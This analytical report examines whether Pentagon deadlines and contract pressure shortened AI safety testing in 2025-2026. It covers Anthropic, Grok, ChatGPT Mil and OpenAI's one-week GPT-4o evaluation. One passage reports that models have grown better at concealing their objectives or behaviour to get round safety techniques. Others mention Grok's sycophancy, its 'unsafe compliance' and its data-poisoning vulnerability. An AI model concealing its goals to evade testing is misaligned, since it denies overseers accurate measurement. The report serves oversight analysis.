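Suppose a new AI model has *a* flaws, and testers find each one at a rate of *b* per day. After *T* days of testing, the number of flaws left is:

$$a e^{-bT}$$

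Each remaining flaw costs the developer *L* after release, and each day of delay costs *c*. The total cost is then:

$$cT + aLe^{-bT}$$

Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as the flaws it turns up would have cost more than the delay. Testers find fewer flaws each day, because fewer are left, and eventually a day's finds are worth exactly *c*. That is the best time to stop:

$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{abL}{c}$$

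The share of flaws still undetected at that point is *c* divided by *abL*, so doubling the cost of delay, *c*, doubles that share.

Suppose *b* is 1/60, so that testers take 60 days on average to find any given flaw, and the other values make 180 days the best stopping time. Testing then misses 5% of the flaws. If delay becomes twice as expensive, the best stopping time falls to about 138 days and testing misses 10%. With a fixed limit of 7 days, it misses 89%.

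| Condition | Days of testing | Share of flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 180 | 5% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 138 | 10% |
| Fixed limit of 30 days | 30 | 61% |
| Fixed limit of 7 days | 7 | 89% |
| Fixed limit of 7 days, 26 teams | 7 | 5% |
| Fixed limit of 7 days, 26 teams that each need 5 days to set up | 7 | 42% |

A developer can also refuse a fixed limit and accept the penalty. In this example, it would accept a 138-day limit if the penalty for refusing were equivalent to more than about 18 days of delay. It would accept a 30-day limit only if the penalty were equivalent to more than 520 days of delay, and a 7-day limit only if it were equivalent to more than 840. The threat of a small penalty could therefore shorten a six-month test by six weeks, but only a very large one would reduce the test to a week. If real developers behave at all like this, moderate cuts are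 the most likely, and outsiders would also find them the hardest to notice.

A short test can still be thorough if several teams search independently, because the rate of discovery rises with the number of teams. Four teams would cut the best stopping time from 180 days to 66 and miss only about 1% of the flaws, if their pay is left out of the calculation. With 26 teams, a developer could find as much in a week as one team finds in six months.

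That only works if every team can start looking for flaws right away. The last row of the table gives each team 5 days to build tools and learn the system, which leaves 2 days for finding flaws, and the share missed rises from 5% to 42%. Some tests can't be divided among teams. In an uplift trial, participants need time to do the task, and hiring more of them makes the result more precise but doesn't help anyone finish sooner. Extra teams don't help with flaws that none of their methods can find. If a fifth of the flaws appear only in a kind of mission that nobody simulates, testing will miss at least 20% of them however many people take part.

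The formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find. In practice, testers find the easy ones first, so a week of real testing would probably catch more than 11% of the flaws, and progress after that would be slower than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out the time needed to fix a flaw and check the fix, and a deadline may allow enough time to find a flaw but not to fix it.

*L*, too, includes only the developer's own losses. If a flaw in a military system kills civilians, most of the harm falls on people who may never be able to sue the developer. A developer that bears half of the harm stops testing 42 days earlier than one that bears all of it, the same change as doubling the cost of delay. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors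 include human extinction*). The company could not pay for all the damage from such a disaster either.

### How much money is at stake

The Pentagon's payments are small compared with the revenue of the companies it buys from. Anthropic's July 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put the company's run rate, its recent revenue projected over a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $19 billion in early March 2026. CBS News later reported $47 billion. The award's maximum annual value therefore fell from about 1.1% of Anthropic's run rate to 0.2%.

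Anthropic earns less than 1% of its annual revenue from government agency contracts, according to its prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure includes many agencies besides the Pentagon.

Exclusion could cost a developer far more than its defence contracts. Hegseth's post of 27 February 2026 barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this would have forced Nvidia, which also does business with the military, to stop selling Anthropic the chips it depends on. The formal designation that followed was narrower. Anthropic told customers it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

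In a court declaration that March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. That figure is a better guide than the 2025 ceiling to what later deals might have been worth. In his own declaration, finance chief Krishna Rao gave separate estimates for narrow and broad readings of the ban, which The Times of India quotes in *Anthropic takes US government to court*.

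| What Anthropic could lose | Amount | Share of its $19 billion run rate in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the July 2025 award, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.5% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | 0.8% |
| 2026 revenue, if customers stop using Claude only in Pentagon work | Hundreds of millions | Roughly 1% to 5% |
| 2026 revenue across the whole business, allowing for customers who leave entirely | "Multiple billions" | 10% or more |

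The last figure depends on how many customers would have been deterred. Rao thought defence contractors and others who rely on the Pentagon might cut their spending with Anthropic by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts. But Rao and Ramasamy were asking a judge to block the government's actions, which gave them a reason to emphasise the harm.

Anthropic's run rate more than doubled in the months after the dispute, so the worst did not happen. But the court blocked the government's actions on 26 March, less than a month after they began, so the growth does not prove that the threat was empty. In the autumn the company still warned investors of possible "material revenue losses".

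In March 2026 Anthropic was earning about $52 million a day, and the award was worth at most $0.27 million a day. The illustrative model can be applied to these sums by assuming that a delayed release would lose the company the same fraction of both. The award would then raise the cost of delay by about 0.5% and shorten the best testing period by less than eight hours, so military revenue on this scale gives a developer little reason to rush.

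Fear of exclusion can shorten testing even when delay itself loses little revenue. Customers keep paying for the old model while they wait for the new one, so suppose a day's delay costs the company 5% of a day's revenue, or $2.6 million. If managers also believe that each extra day adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $3 billion, the expected cost of delay rises by $3 million a day. That more than doubles the cost and would take about 46 days off a 180-day test.

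The size of the incentive depends mostly on whether developers think officials would punish slowness the way Hegseth punished a refusal over contract terms. His January memo set no penalty for slow delivery, so a developer would have to infer one from how he treated Anthropic. Officials can also restrict exports, as the Department of Commerce did in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, and the department later lifted the restrictions. A company that has been through this may value officials' goodwill far more than the money from any contract.

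Investors add to the pressure. Rao told the court that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion in outside capital and earned little more than $5 billion in revenue to date, and that it might be unable to train its next models if investors lost confidence. The contracts may also become more valuable. According to Ramasamy, the run rate from public-sector customers grew fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026.

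Anthropic faced all of these losses and still refused Hegseth's terms. It also says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Sums of that size clearly don't determine everything the company does. As a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, as it explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

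Both refusals, though, are weak evidence about what a company would do with its test schedule. They were public stands on principle that customers and staff could admire, whereas a manager could quietly cut two weeks from a red-teaming exercise and justify it by pointing to good early results. Other developers may also depend more on the government than Anthropic does. SpaceX, for example, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business.

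### Do faster updates make the military safer?

If Hegseth is right that models keep getting more robust, a new model tested hastily might still be safer than an old one tested carefully. A deadline that shortens testing could then reduce overall risk.

In the illustrative model, suppose the old version started with 100 flaws and 180 days of testing left 5. A new version tested for 138 days would also end up with 5 if it started with 50. With 30 days of testing, it would have to start with about 8, and with 7 days, fewer than 6. Halving the number of flaws from one version to the next seems possible, but a reduction of more than 90% is much less likely, so the argument that a better new version can make up for lost testing works only when the cut in testing is modest.

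A developer can best meet a military buyer's deadline by fully testing the public version of a model first and rushing only the government variant. The military then gets most of the new version's improvements, and the added risk comes from the changes the developer made for government.

But counting flaws leaves out how much harm each one does. People give a more capable model bigger tasks and check its work less. If each flaw does twice as much damage, a new version with half as many flaws is no safer than the old one.

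Kane and Chaudhry stress that reliability also varies greatly by task. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Analysts who have used the old version for months know roughly which of its answers to double-check. They have to learn this again with a replacement, and until they do, they may trust answers they should have checked.

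Newer models may also be harder to test. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If testers needed twice as long to find each flaw, 180 days of testing would miss 22% of flaws instead of 5%. When testers find fewer flaws in a newer model, it may have fewer flaws or its flaws may take longer to find, and the less time testers have, the harder it is to tell which.

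## What happened when the Pentagon set dates for particular models?

Between December 2025 and September 2026, the Pentagon and its suppliers set dates for launching AI models, removing Claude from classified systems and demonstrating seven priority projects. They missed several of these dates. No public account shows a developer cutting its own tests to meet a date, but officials approved xAI's Grok model after colleagues had warned about its safety.

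| Case | Date set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | None announced, as far as is clear | Launched 9 December 2025 |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | "Early 2026" | Launched 31 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Early July 2026 | Launched 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's answer on "all lawful uses" | 27 February 2026 | Anthropic refused |
| Removal of Claude from classified systems | End of September 2026 | About 90% complete on 10 September |
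| First demonstrations of the seven projects | 9 July 2026 | Reportedly missed |

### Gemini and the launch of GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a government variant of Google's Gemini, five months after it announced its award to Google. Many staff did not know it was coming. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts DefenseScoop's reporting from that month, which described the rollout as hasty. Workers saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. People in one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it, until they saw a memo and videos from Hegseth.

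Hegseth told the workforce that he expected everyone to log in, learn the tool and "incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

The alarm over the pop-up is good evidence of poor communication but weak evidence about testing, because the same people would have been alarmed even if Google had tested the variant for a year. The rush may have weakened a later safeguard, though, because staff who don't know the rules for a tool are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

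Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later acknowledged the confusion. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* quotes him as saying that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that". Michael was explaining why only 80,000 people used the tools at first, so he probably meant that the Pentagon had got past the confusion, not that it had ignored the rules.

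The Pentagon has mostly pointed to the number of users as proof that the portal works. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that when the Pentagon announced new AI agreements in May, its only evidence of success was that 1.3 million employees had used the tools and entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures don't measure how often the answers were right.

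It is unclear whether Google shortened its tests of the government variant. The Pentagon cleared the variant for Impact Level 5, so some security review took place, but accounts of the launch don't give the review's length. The 30-day rule can't have caused the haste, since Hegseth issued it a month later.

At the launch, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Gemini remained the portal's only frontier model for almost nine months.

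### Grok

The Pentagon agreed in December 2025 to bring Grok to the portal. An article on the website of JTNC, a military networking centre, gives the promised date as "early 2026".

Several government teams had already examined the model. Most public information about their conclusions comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied heavily on anonymous sources.

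| Reviewer | Date | Reported conclusion | Basis of the public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | Grok raised security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not | People familiar with the classified review |
| CDAO | Biden administration | Training data was hard to trace, safeguards were weak and xAI had done too little red-teaming | People familiar with the matter |
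| General Services Administration (GSA) safety team | 2025 | Grok 4 was suitable within the agency's guidelines | A news summary |
| GSA team studying AI | By February 2026 | Grok showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | A quotation from the team's report |
| The Pentagon's Responsible AI team | By February 2026 | Grok had safety problems and might not meet government ethics standards | People familiar with the team's memos |

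The NSA has the most expertise of these reviewers, but its finding is the hardest to assess. The review is classified, so the public doesn't know what the concerns were or how serious. It was 15 months old when the Pentagon accepted Grok for classified use, and xAI had since released newer versions. A problem with how xAI handles data could have persisted through all of them, while a problem with the 2024 model itself might have disappeared. According to the Journal's sources, the finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok at the time of the review.

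In September 2025, the GSA announced that any federal agency could get Grok for 42 cents (GSA, 2025). Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI's Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, a summary of press reports, says the deal followed internal tests that found Grok 4 suitable. Yet FedScoop noted at the time that Grok was missing from USAi, the GSA's own site for testing models. It was still missing in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal. By then, GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site, and they did so without adding the model.

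The two GSA findings may be compatible. "Unguarded configurations" presumably means the model without the filters that a government customer can add. A model can do badly without them and still pass with them. The quoted sentence is therefore a poor guide to how the version on GenAI.mil behaves, though it suggests that users' safety depends heavily on those filters.

Retellings of the Journal's article add information but also make it less clear who said what. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, writes that the GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. Another widely repeated claim is that Grok is unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data behind a model. The Journal attributes this to people who had reviewed Grok in government, without naming their agency, while Particle.news'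 *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings* attributes a similar claim to the GSA.

Warren (2026) raised these concerns with Hegseth in a letter dated 15 March. She had no separate access to the reviews and quoted the Journal. Her quotation on the NSA omits the words "people familiar with the review said", so the finding looks firmer in her letter than in the article. She also cited scandals over the public version of Grok, including hundreds of thousands of private chats that appeared on Google and millions of sexualised images. These are fair reasons to doubt xAI's care, but they involve a consumer product with different hosting and settings.

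Warren's questions are more useful than her evidence. She asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found, and whether it had done any test and evaluation of Grok. A month earlier, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had sent questions about data, including whether X or any third party would have access to the Pentagon's prompts. The questions show that the senators had not been able to find out whether the Pentagon did the tests, not that it skipped them. In July, Warren was still complaining about the Pentagon's "continued refusal" to explain its AI contracts.

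The decision became public on 23 February. An unnamed defence official told Axios that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). The warnings came before the decision, according to the opening of the Journal's article, quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). None of these accounts names the person who approved the agreement.

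The Pentagon's motive is clearer. Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, but the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off, and xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude. The Journal's sources said officials did find it effective at playing an adversary in war games.

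Matthew Johnson, who led the Responsible AI team, had left the Pentagon about ten days earlier. According to the Journal's sources, he resigned partly because he felt safety and governance had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. When the Journal contacted him, Johnson pointed to a LinkedIn post praising his team, which he said had faced "impossible situations".

The Pentagon did not answer the reviewers' criticisms directly. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would put Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". He later defended the partnership, arguing that a single prompt doesn't define what a model can do for the government, according to Attack of the Fanboy. That is a reasonable reply to someone who judges Grok by one scandalous answer, but it doesn't address the GSA team's point that the failures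 went beyond edge cases.

Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, said that the agency evaluates models rigorously and had followed its usual procedures with xAI. He added that the agency was determined "to keep it on schedule", one of the few times an official has mentioned a timetable and a safety review of Grok together.

xAI did not respond to the Journal or Axios. The only reply attributed to the company is in the second Particle.news summary. It says that the head of the GSA took his concerns to the White House, whose chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI. The company reportedly told her that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. A separate platform would answer many of the complaints about the public chatbot, but the summary gives no details of the fixes.

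Approval did not mean immediate use. In March a senior Pentagon official said Grok was "onboarded" for classified work but not yet active, according to The Mainstream's *Warren questions Pentagon over xAI Grok access to classified systems*. On 12 June DefenseScoop (2026) still described Grok as a future addition to the portal. Grok arrived on 31 August, at least five months late if "early 2026" meant the first quarter.

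In Grok's case, officials overrode warnings from inside the government. The reviewers apparently had no veto, and it is unclear whether anyone shortened a formal review. The portal date slipped, so xAI and the Pentagon had half a year in which they could have fixed problems.

No public evidence shows that a deadline shortened xAI's own testing. The complaint about xAI's red-teaming dates from the Biden administration, when the CDAO was declining to use Grok, so the thin testing at that point had a cause other than a deadline.

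### ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would bring a custom version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, but gave no date. On 16 June, Mohammed Husain, who works on delivering OpenAI's cyber products, told a conference that ChatGPT was "going live extremely soon" and that he expected an announcement in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* added the condition that the system still needed its certification for sensitive data.

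ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, about eight weeks late. The earlier date was a forecast Husain made at a conference, not a contractual promise, so OpenAI may have faced no penalty for missing it.

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained the delay, as far as the press accounts show. It was probably caused by the security approval for the Pentagon's own environment, not by the model. Nextgov reported months of security testing before the launch, and Husain's date depended on the certification. Other federal agencies had used ChatGPT since at least January 2025, and by June they could get GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud.

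Other explanations are possible. OpenAI was also delaying a public launch at the time. DW reported that it postponed GPT-5.6 in June while US officials reviewed the model's security risks, then released it weeks later. The company may have been short of staff or wanted to give the military something newer. The Pentagon also launched ChatGPT and Grok on the same day, so one may have been held until the other was ready. These explanations fit the dates, but no account confirms any of them.

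The Pentagon made the launch easier by limiting it. ChatGPT Mil opened with chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, and the Pentagon said more features would follow. A supplier that leaves out a feature doesn't have to test it yet, so staging a launch can save time without making the tests worse. But users can lose time when a tool arrives late or incomplete. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil lacked features such as access from other software. This is only one person's estimate.

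OpenAI's tests of the variant are harder to judge. Its February announcement described safeguards but gave no test results. The right tests also depend on the permitted uses, which remain vague. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI's separate agreement for classified work limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions without human involvement. For its article *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, NOTUS asked whether ChatGPT Mil could be used for targeting, intelligence analysis or operational planning. A Pentagon official replied that the portal's tools could handle sensitive unclassified data, which didn't answer the question.

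The date slipped, and the Pentagon apparently accepted the delay rather than launch without the approval. This is mild evidence that the Pentagon doesn't always put speed first, at least for office software. It is unknown whether OpenAI shortened any of its own tests.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal of Hegseth's February ultimatum forced the Pentagon to find replacements for Claude quickly, and their testing is hard to account for.

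The US military was already using Claude extensively in its operations. US forces had used it through Palantir's software in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The war on Iran began the day after Hegseth's deadline. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth couldn't remove the model immediately, and defence officials had admitted to Axios that replacing it would be very difficult.

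Rival developers reached agreements quickly. xAI already had one by 23 February, when Axios reported that the Pentagon had contacted OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency". One source said the two sides were "not close" to a deal, but OpenAI announced an agreement five days later, on 28 February. Google, which was also in talks that week, was on the Pentagon's list by 1 May.

The list that day had eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it would put their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold classified data. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as growth from one vendor to eight, though xAI and OpenAI had made their deals in February. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and only some compete directly with Claude.

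Reflection is the strangest choice because the company had not publicly released any AI model, as Warren pointed out in July. Outsiders therefore had no public version to test. The Pentagon may have seen impressive private results, but Warren was still asking what criteria it had used.

Companies can agree terms in five days and then test for months before anyone uses the model, so a fast deal doesn't prove that testing was rushed. Some of the haste may also have been a bargaining tactic. Warren cites press reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its conditions. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it had refused to offer Anthropic, which is a good question because OpenAI says its agreement keeps limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

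The migration is more revealing than the signatures because it replaced a model that people were using in a war. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of September at the latest, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the remaining tenth of the classified work was on track to move by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

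If that is right, soldiers using Maven, where a mistake could kill someone, probably got a replacement for Claude before office staff got ChatGPT Mil for tasks such as travel forms. The Pentagon had an urgent reason to change Maven, and Palantir could connect another model to software that already worked, which may explain the order. But if officials had matched the length of testing to the danger, one would expect the office staff to have got their model first.

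Michael judged the change a success. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He gave no error rates, and users who can tell at once that a model is quick and pleasant to use may not discover for months that it misreads a certain kind of report. Michael is also responsible for the migration, so he had reason to describe it favourably.

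His argument for using several suppliers is stronger. He said that depending on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the lead in AI changes from month to month. A military with several tested models can also drop one that turns out to be unsafe. But each additional model needs testing, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

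The Pentagon imposed the supply chain designation under two different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Because the laws are separate, both rulings can stand, and the second is enough to support restrictions on Claude in Pentagon work.

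A U.S. appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued presence in its systems as a national security risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

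The decision could affect other developers' behaviour. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the result troubling and argues that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in limiting the government's power over them. The ruling still makes exclusion a more credible threat, but nobody has shown that it has led a developer to shorten its tests.

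Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected. The policy covers catastrophic risks, not what the military may do with Claude, so Anthropic could have accepted Hegseth's terms without changing it, and the revision did not meet his demand. Establishing a link would require internal messages or testimony connecting the revision to the Pentagon.

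On the available evidence, Hegseth's ultimatum did not shorten Anthropic's testing, but whether it shortened testing at the companies that replaced Anthropic is unknown. The best evidence would be the test records for the models that moved onto Maven between March and the summer, including the date each model arrived, the tests that xAI and OpenAI ran on their classified variants, and the Pentagon's comparison of each model with Claude. In her July letter, Warren asked what internal testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models for a particular use, and an answer would do much to settle the question.

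### The July demonstrations

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the July deadline for demonstrating Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their status. They are the only source for this claim, and they don't say which demonstrations failed to take place. GenAI.mil is one of the seven, and by 9 July it had been running for seven months with about 1.5 million users, so the Pentagon can hardly have missed the deadline for every project. Some of the others involve secret work, so a project leader could have shown a prototype to a few officers on a classified network and reported it to the deputy secretary without leaving a public trace.

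Kane and Chaudhry may well be right about most of the projects. They had expected the demonstrations to show that small teams were adapting the technology quickly in near-operational conditions. The Pentagon eagerly publicises its successes with GenAI.mil, so its silence about the other projects suggests that they may not have succeeded.

On this evidence, the deadline probably slipped for some of the projects, but nobody has made the reasons public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a team postponed its demonstration because it found a serious fault, which would have been the right decision, or was late because it couldn't hire programmers, which would have taught it nothing about safety.

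## Which AI releases are known to have had shortened safety testing?

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week before releasing the model in May 2024. This is the best-documented case of shortened testing, because a member of the company's testing team confirmed that the tests took a week and admitted that the schedule was tight. There is also useful evidence about o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All three were commercial launches.

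The sources do not share a baseline for what counts as shortened testing. OpenAI employees thought a week was too little for GPT-4o. The Financial Times compared o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Anthropic wrote of "time pressure" on Opus 4.6 but did not say how long testing normally takes.

### Published testing times

Developers rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model, but they more often reveal how long outsiders had access to it. These figures appear in system cards and evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so OpenAI's system cards are the better source for GPT-4.5 and o3. Press reports and later system cards supply some of the remaining information.

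| Release | Who tested, and for how long | Version tested | Reason for the time limit, and developer's comment | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's testers, six months | Unclear | None | Newspaper report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI staff, one week; outside red-teamers, about ten weeks | Staff: apparently the final one; red-teamers: several snapshots | Launch date set by OpenAI's leaders; OpenAI "didn't cut corners" | Newspaper report with unnamed sources; system card |
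| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR, 6 days | Unclear | None | Evaluator's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR, about a week | Unclear | None | Evaluator's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR, 7 days | Earlier snapshot | None | System card |
| o3, April 2025 | METR, 15 days; some testers, only "days" | METR: earlier snapshots | Commercial rivalry; OpenAI says it balanced speed and thoroughness | System card; newspaper report with unnamed sources |
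| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, three weeks | Early snapshot at first | None | Evaluator's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, less than a week each | UK institute: early snapshot | None; Anthropic admits "fairly short notice" | System card; research paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR, two weeks | Unclear | None | Evaluator's report |
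| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute, 8 days; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one week | Unclear | None | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute, three working days; US center, one week | UK institute: early snapshot | Anthropic mentions "time pressure" and "compressed" timelines | System card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Government bodies and other outsiders, time unclear | Mostly the final one | None | System card |
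| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days | Two earlier snapshots | None | System card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, time not given | Final | None | Evaluator's report |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR, time unclear | Unclear | None | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI staff and Gray Swan, time unclear | Unclear | None | System card |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, second half of 2026 | METR, time unclear; UK institute, no access to Mythos 5.1 before release | Unclear | None | System card; news report |

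None of these sources blames a military customer for a short test.

Some testing periods have grown longer and others shorter. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, about a week each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's time with Claude fell. It had eight days with Opus 4.5, or six working days if they ran consecutively from 13 November, and three working days with Opus 4.6. The institute may have run different tests on the two models, so the drop doesn't prove that its second evaluation was less thorough.

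Nearly all of these periods are shorter than outside guidance recommends. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and a 2025 standard called AEF-1 gives the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5's testing period came closest to this guidance. METR received a first snapshot of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August.

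As miclchen points out, a tester who receives a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to evaluate it. The published times may also not be typical, because many developers brought in outside testers without disclosing how long they had. The table includes a developer that reports a three-day test but omits one that hides a very short test.

### GPT-4o and the launch party

The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to speed through GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The model was the first big trial of OpenAI's new procedure for catastrophic risks, less than a year after the company had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, said the company had invited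 employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one of them said "we basically failed at the process."

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had tested the model extensively and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The system card supports part of her account. Outside red-teamers worked on successive snapshots of the model from early March but did not finish until late June, about six weeks after the launch.

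The most useful account comes from a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the catastrophic-risk tests. He spoke for the company, also anonymously, and confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed".

He also said that the team began practising the tests a few weeks before the launch so that it could start as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such preparation lets a team get more done in a short test. In April, the team had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would keep its launch date but release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

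The review after the tests may have been the weakest part of the schedule. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A week can be long enough to run a set of tests but too short to also investigate a strange score.

The anonymous employees and the company's representative agree that testing was squeezed into a week to meet the launch date. None of the employees' published remarks describes a skipped test, so "didn't cut corners" could be true in the narrow sense that OpenAI ran every test on its list. The employees objected that leaders had set the date before anyone knew the results, which Held's statement doesn't address.

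OpenAI's own statements make it well established that safety testing of GPT-4o was shortened. Anonymous testimony alone is usually hard to weigh, because readers can't check what the speakers saw or whether they have a grudge. But a company representative said that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team had decided not to do it again, and Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. A company has little reason to promise more time if it thinks it allowed enough. It is not known whether the shorter testing changed any result, and the employees themselves had expected GPT-4o to pass.

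Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names, but their statements add little about the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, wrote days after the launch that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about the company's general priorities. William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work rushed to meet a shipping date. He had resigned in February, three months before the launch, so he was probably describing earlier products.

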